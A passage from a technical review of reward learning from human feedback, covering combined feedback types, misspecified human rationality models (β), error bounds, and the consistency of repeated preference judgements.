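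The team then trained a machine on each learned reward. In the table, random behaviour scores 0 and near-optimal behaviour scores 100. In the first two columns of scores, the combination had all the answers of all four kinds, so it had more feedback than any single kind. In the last two, every method had the same total number of answers.

| Task | Best single kind | All four, more answers | Best single kind, equal total | All four, equal total |
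|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 (stops) | 100 | 62 (ratings) | 62 |
| Grid with a rare reward | 95 (demonstrations) | 100 | 70 (comparisons) | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 (comparisons) | 95 | 75 (comparisons) | 46 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 116 (demonstrations) | 94 | 116 (demonstrations) | 112 |

In two further tasks, the best single kind of feedback did at least as well as the combination in both tests. Much of the benefit on the grids therefore came from having more answers. Some pairs did better with the same total number of answers. Demonstrations with ratings scored 99 on the cliff and 88 on the rare reward, but only 56 on the trap. A search chose how to divide the answers among the kinds by measuring success under the true reward, which nobody could do for a real passenger.

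Combining kinds of feedback was more clearly useful as protection against a wrong model of how people answer. The researchers made comparisons or demonstrations almost random, added noise to ratings, or made supervisors slow to intervene, while the learner kept its old assumptions. The table shows scores averaged over the three grids.

| Kind with a wrong answer model | That kind alone, right model | That kind alone, wrong model | All four kinds, one model wrong |
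|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 73 | 37 | 91 |
| Demonstrations | 74 | 23 | 54 |
| Ratings | 53 | 32 | 100 |
| Stops | 73 | 32 | 97 |

Combining all four kinds of feedback scored 98 when every model of how people answer was correct, and 49 when all four models were wrong. When only one model was wrong, the other three kinds of feedback could compensate for it, unless the wrong model was the one for demonstrations. This may be because the learner treated every action in a demonstration as a nearly perfect choice.

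### When the learner overrates people

A learner that overestimates people's accuracy can reach the wrong conclusion even when it has only one kind of answer. Suppose a cautious passenger with a β of 1 compares A with B ten times and picks B seven times, about as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The learner's belief depends on the β it assumes.

| Assumed β | Cautious (true) | Balanced | Hurried |
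|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | less than 0.0001 |

If the learner assumes a β of 5, a cautious passenger should pick A only about once in 150 answers. Such a passenger would almost never pick A three times in ten, so the learner concludes that the passenger likes both drives equally. More answers would make the learner even more certain of this. The car would then have no reason to prefer any of A, B and C. If it chose among them at random, the average regret would be 0.5. Assuming too low a β is much less harmful here, since the learner still favours the right candidate and only needs more answers to be sure.

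Basu and colleagues estimated a high β when drivers answered feature questions as well as comparisons. A learner that applied this β to drivers who only answer comparisons would eventually make the same mistake.

The error occurs only because the candidates' weights have a fixed total. If the learner could also shrink all the weights, it could attribute the passenger's mistakes to small reward differences, and the wrong β would not cause an error. But when two kinds of answer share one reward, shrinking the weights to fit one kind may worsen the fit to the other. The ratio between the two kinds' β coefficients therefore matters even when the learner can scale the reward.

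Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove the general pattern. If a person never errs, the true reward fits their answers best whatever β the learner assumes. If the person makes a mistaken choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate of β.

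They also tested a way to estimate β. The learner first gives people a known reward to pursue, such as "red squares are worth 2", and finds the β that best explains their answers. In simulated grid worlds, a learner with 20 of these calibration answers did about as well as one that knew the true β. When people were very noisy, it did much better than one that assumed a β of 1. The fitted β also helped when simulated people were short-sighted, even though they did not follow the noisy-choice formula at all. It did not help when they were too optimistic about what would happen.

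β also affects which question the learner should ask. Jeon and colleagues had found in simulations that demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues show that this order is not reliable. A demonstration is a choice from a huge set, and a careless person often lands on an option that reveals little. A comparison can leave such options out, so it is more informative when β is low. In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β to each kind improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, made little difference for comparisons, and helped most when the learner chose between the two. Seven people is a small sample, and they too were pursuing rewards that the researchers had assigned.

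### How wrong an answer model can be

Even with a well-fitted β, the answer model is only approximately right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much error in the inferred reward results from a given error in the answer model, and prove two results about demonstrations.

The first result is discouraging because, when actions are continuous, as in steering, a person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. But the proof relies on a person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which a real driver is unlikely to do.

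The second result is a bound. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the weights is at most

(2 / c) × D

where D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the assumed model, on average over the situations they encounter. Halving D halves the bound. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change, in whichever direction it curves least. This matters for complex rewards. If the model includes a weight that barely affects behaviour, as κ barely affected some of the earlier answers, c is close to zero and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Adding parameters can therefore make a reward model more vulnerable to the same small error in the answer model.

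Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft. They misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the team brought its assumed model of human behaviour closer to how these people steered, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. The only unknown was the position of the landing pad, so the experiment did not test rewards with many unknown weights.

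The type of error matters as well as the amount. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people make noisy but far-sighted choices did far more damage than the irrationality itself. One of its simulated people looks only a few steps ahead and goes for a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further away. A learner that assumes this person saw both rewards concludes that the small one is almost as good as the large one.

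Comparisons are open to this kind of error too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that when researchers changed what people believed about a machine's abilities, those people's preferences between its behaviours also changed. A passenger may prefer drive A only because they trust the car to overtake safely, but the usual formula treats their answer as a judgement of the drive alone.

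*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argued against using one fixed β for all of a person's answers. Its method adjusts β according to the signs of bias it detects, which improved the learned reward even when the detection was imperfect. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, since a language model may overrule what people explicitly said.

### How consistently people answer

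One way to measure reliability is to ask the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot responses to questions they had asked in the past. One response drew on stored personal information. Participants could rate one response as slightly or much better, or both as about the same. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their first answers.

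If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The last column of the table gives the p that would produce each row's observed agreement if all the questions in that row were equally hard.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
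| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

The difference between "slightly" and "much" is in the expected direction, but with so few answers it could easily be chance. Some people may also have changed their minds in three days, which is not an error, but anyone who remembered their first answer would look more consistent than they were.

The team tested its reward model only on the 291 answers that called one response much better. A weighted sum of about 12 features, such as how relevant the personal information was, correctly predicted 72.8% of them. Large pretrained reward models averaged 58.8%. Judging by the table, about 85% of "much better" answers seem to go to people's usual favourite, so a better model, perhaps a more complex one, could still improve on 72.8%.

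Stated strength served here to filter out unreliable answers, much as letting simulated drivers skip hard feature questions helped in Basu and colleagues' study. But the filter removed more than half of the answers that expressed a preference, even though, by the figures above, a "slightly" answer carries about a third as much information as a "much" answer. The learner could keep both by treating them as different kinds of feedback, each with its own β.

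Disagreement between a person's ratings and comparisons is harder to interpret. Suppose the earlier example also has a cutpoint of 2.5 between "fine" and "good", and the cautious passenger rates A and B separately, then compares them. The two ratings will be equal 32% of the time and will contradict the comparison 27% of the time, even though the passenger's reward never changes. Only a contradiction rate well above 27% would suggest that one of the answer models is wrong.

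Researchers also have to weigh reliability against the time an answer takes. Some richer answers add little time. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers took roughly 6–10% longer to say what a better response is worth than to make a comparison. Other answers take much longer. In the study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, people took about four times as long to rank four words as to label one. Jeon and colleagues note that a learner can factor in this time when selecting questions, but Ghosal and colleagues left out both time and mental effort. The large simulated comparisons of feedback also measured the number of answers rather than the time they would take, so they can't establish which kind of feedback makes the best use of a person's time.
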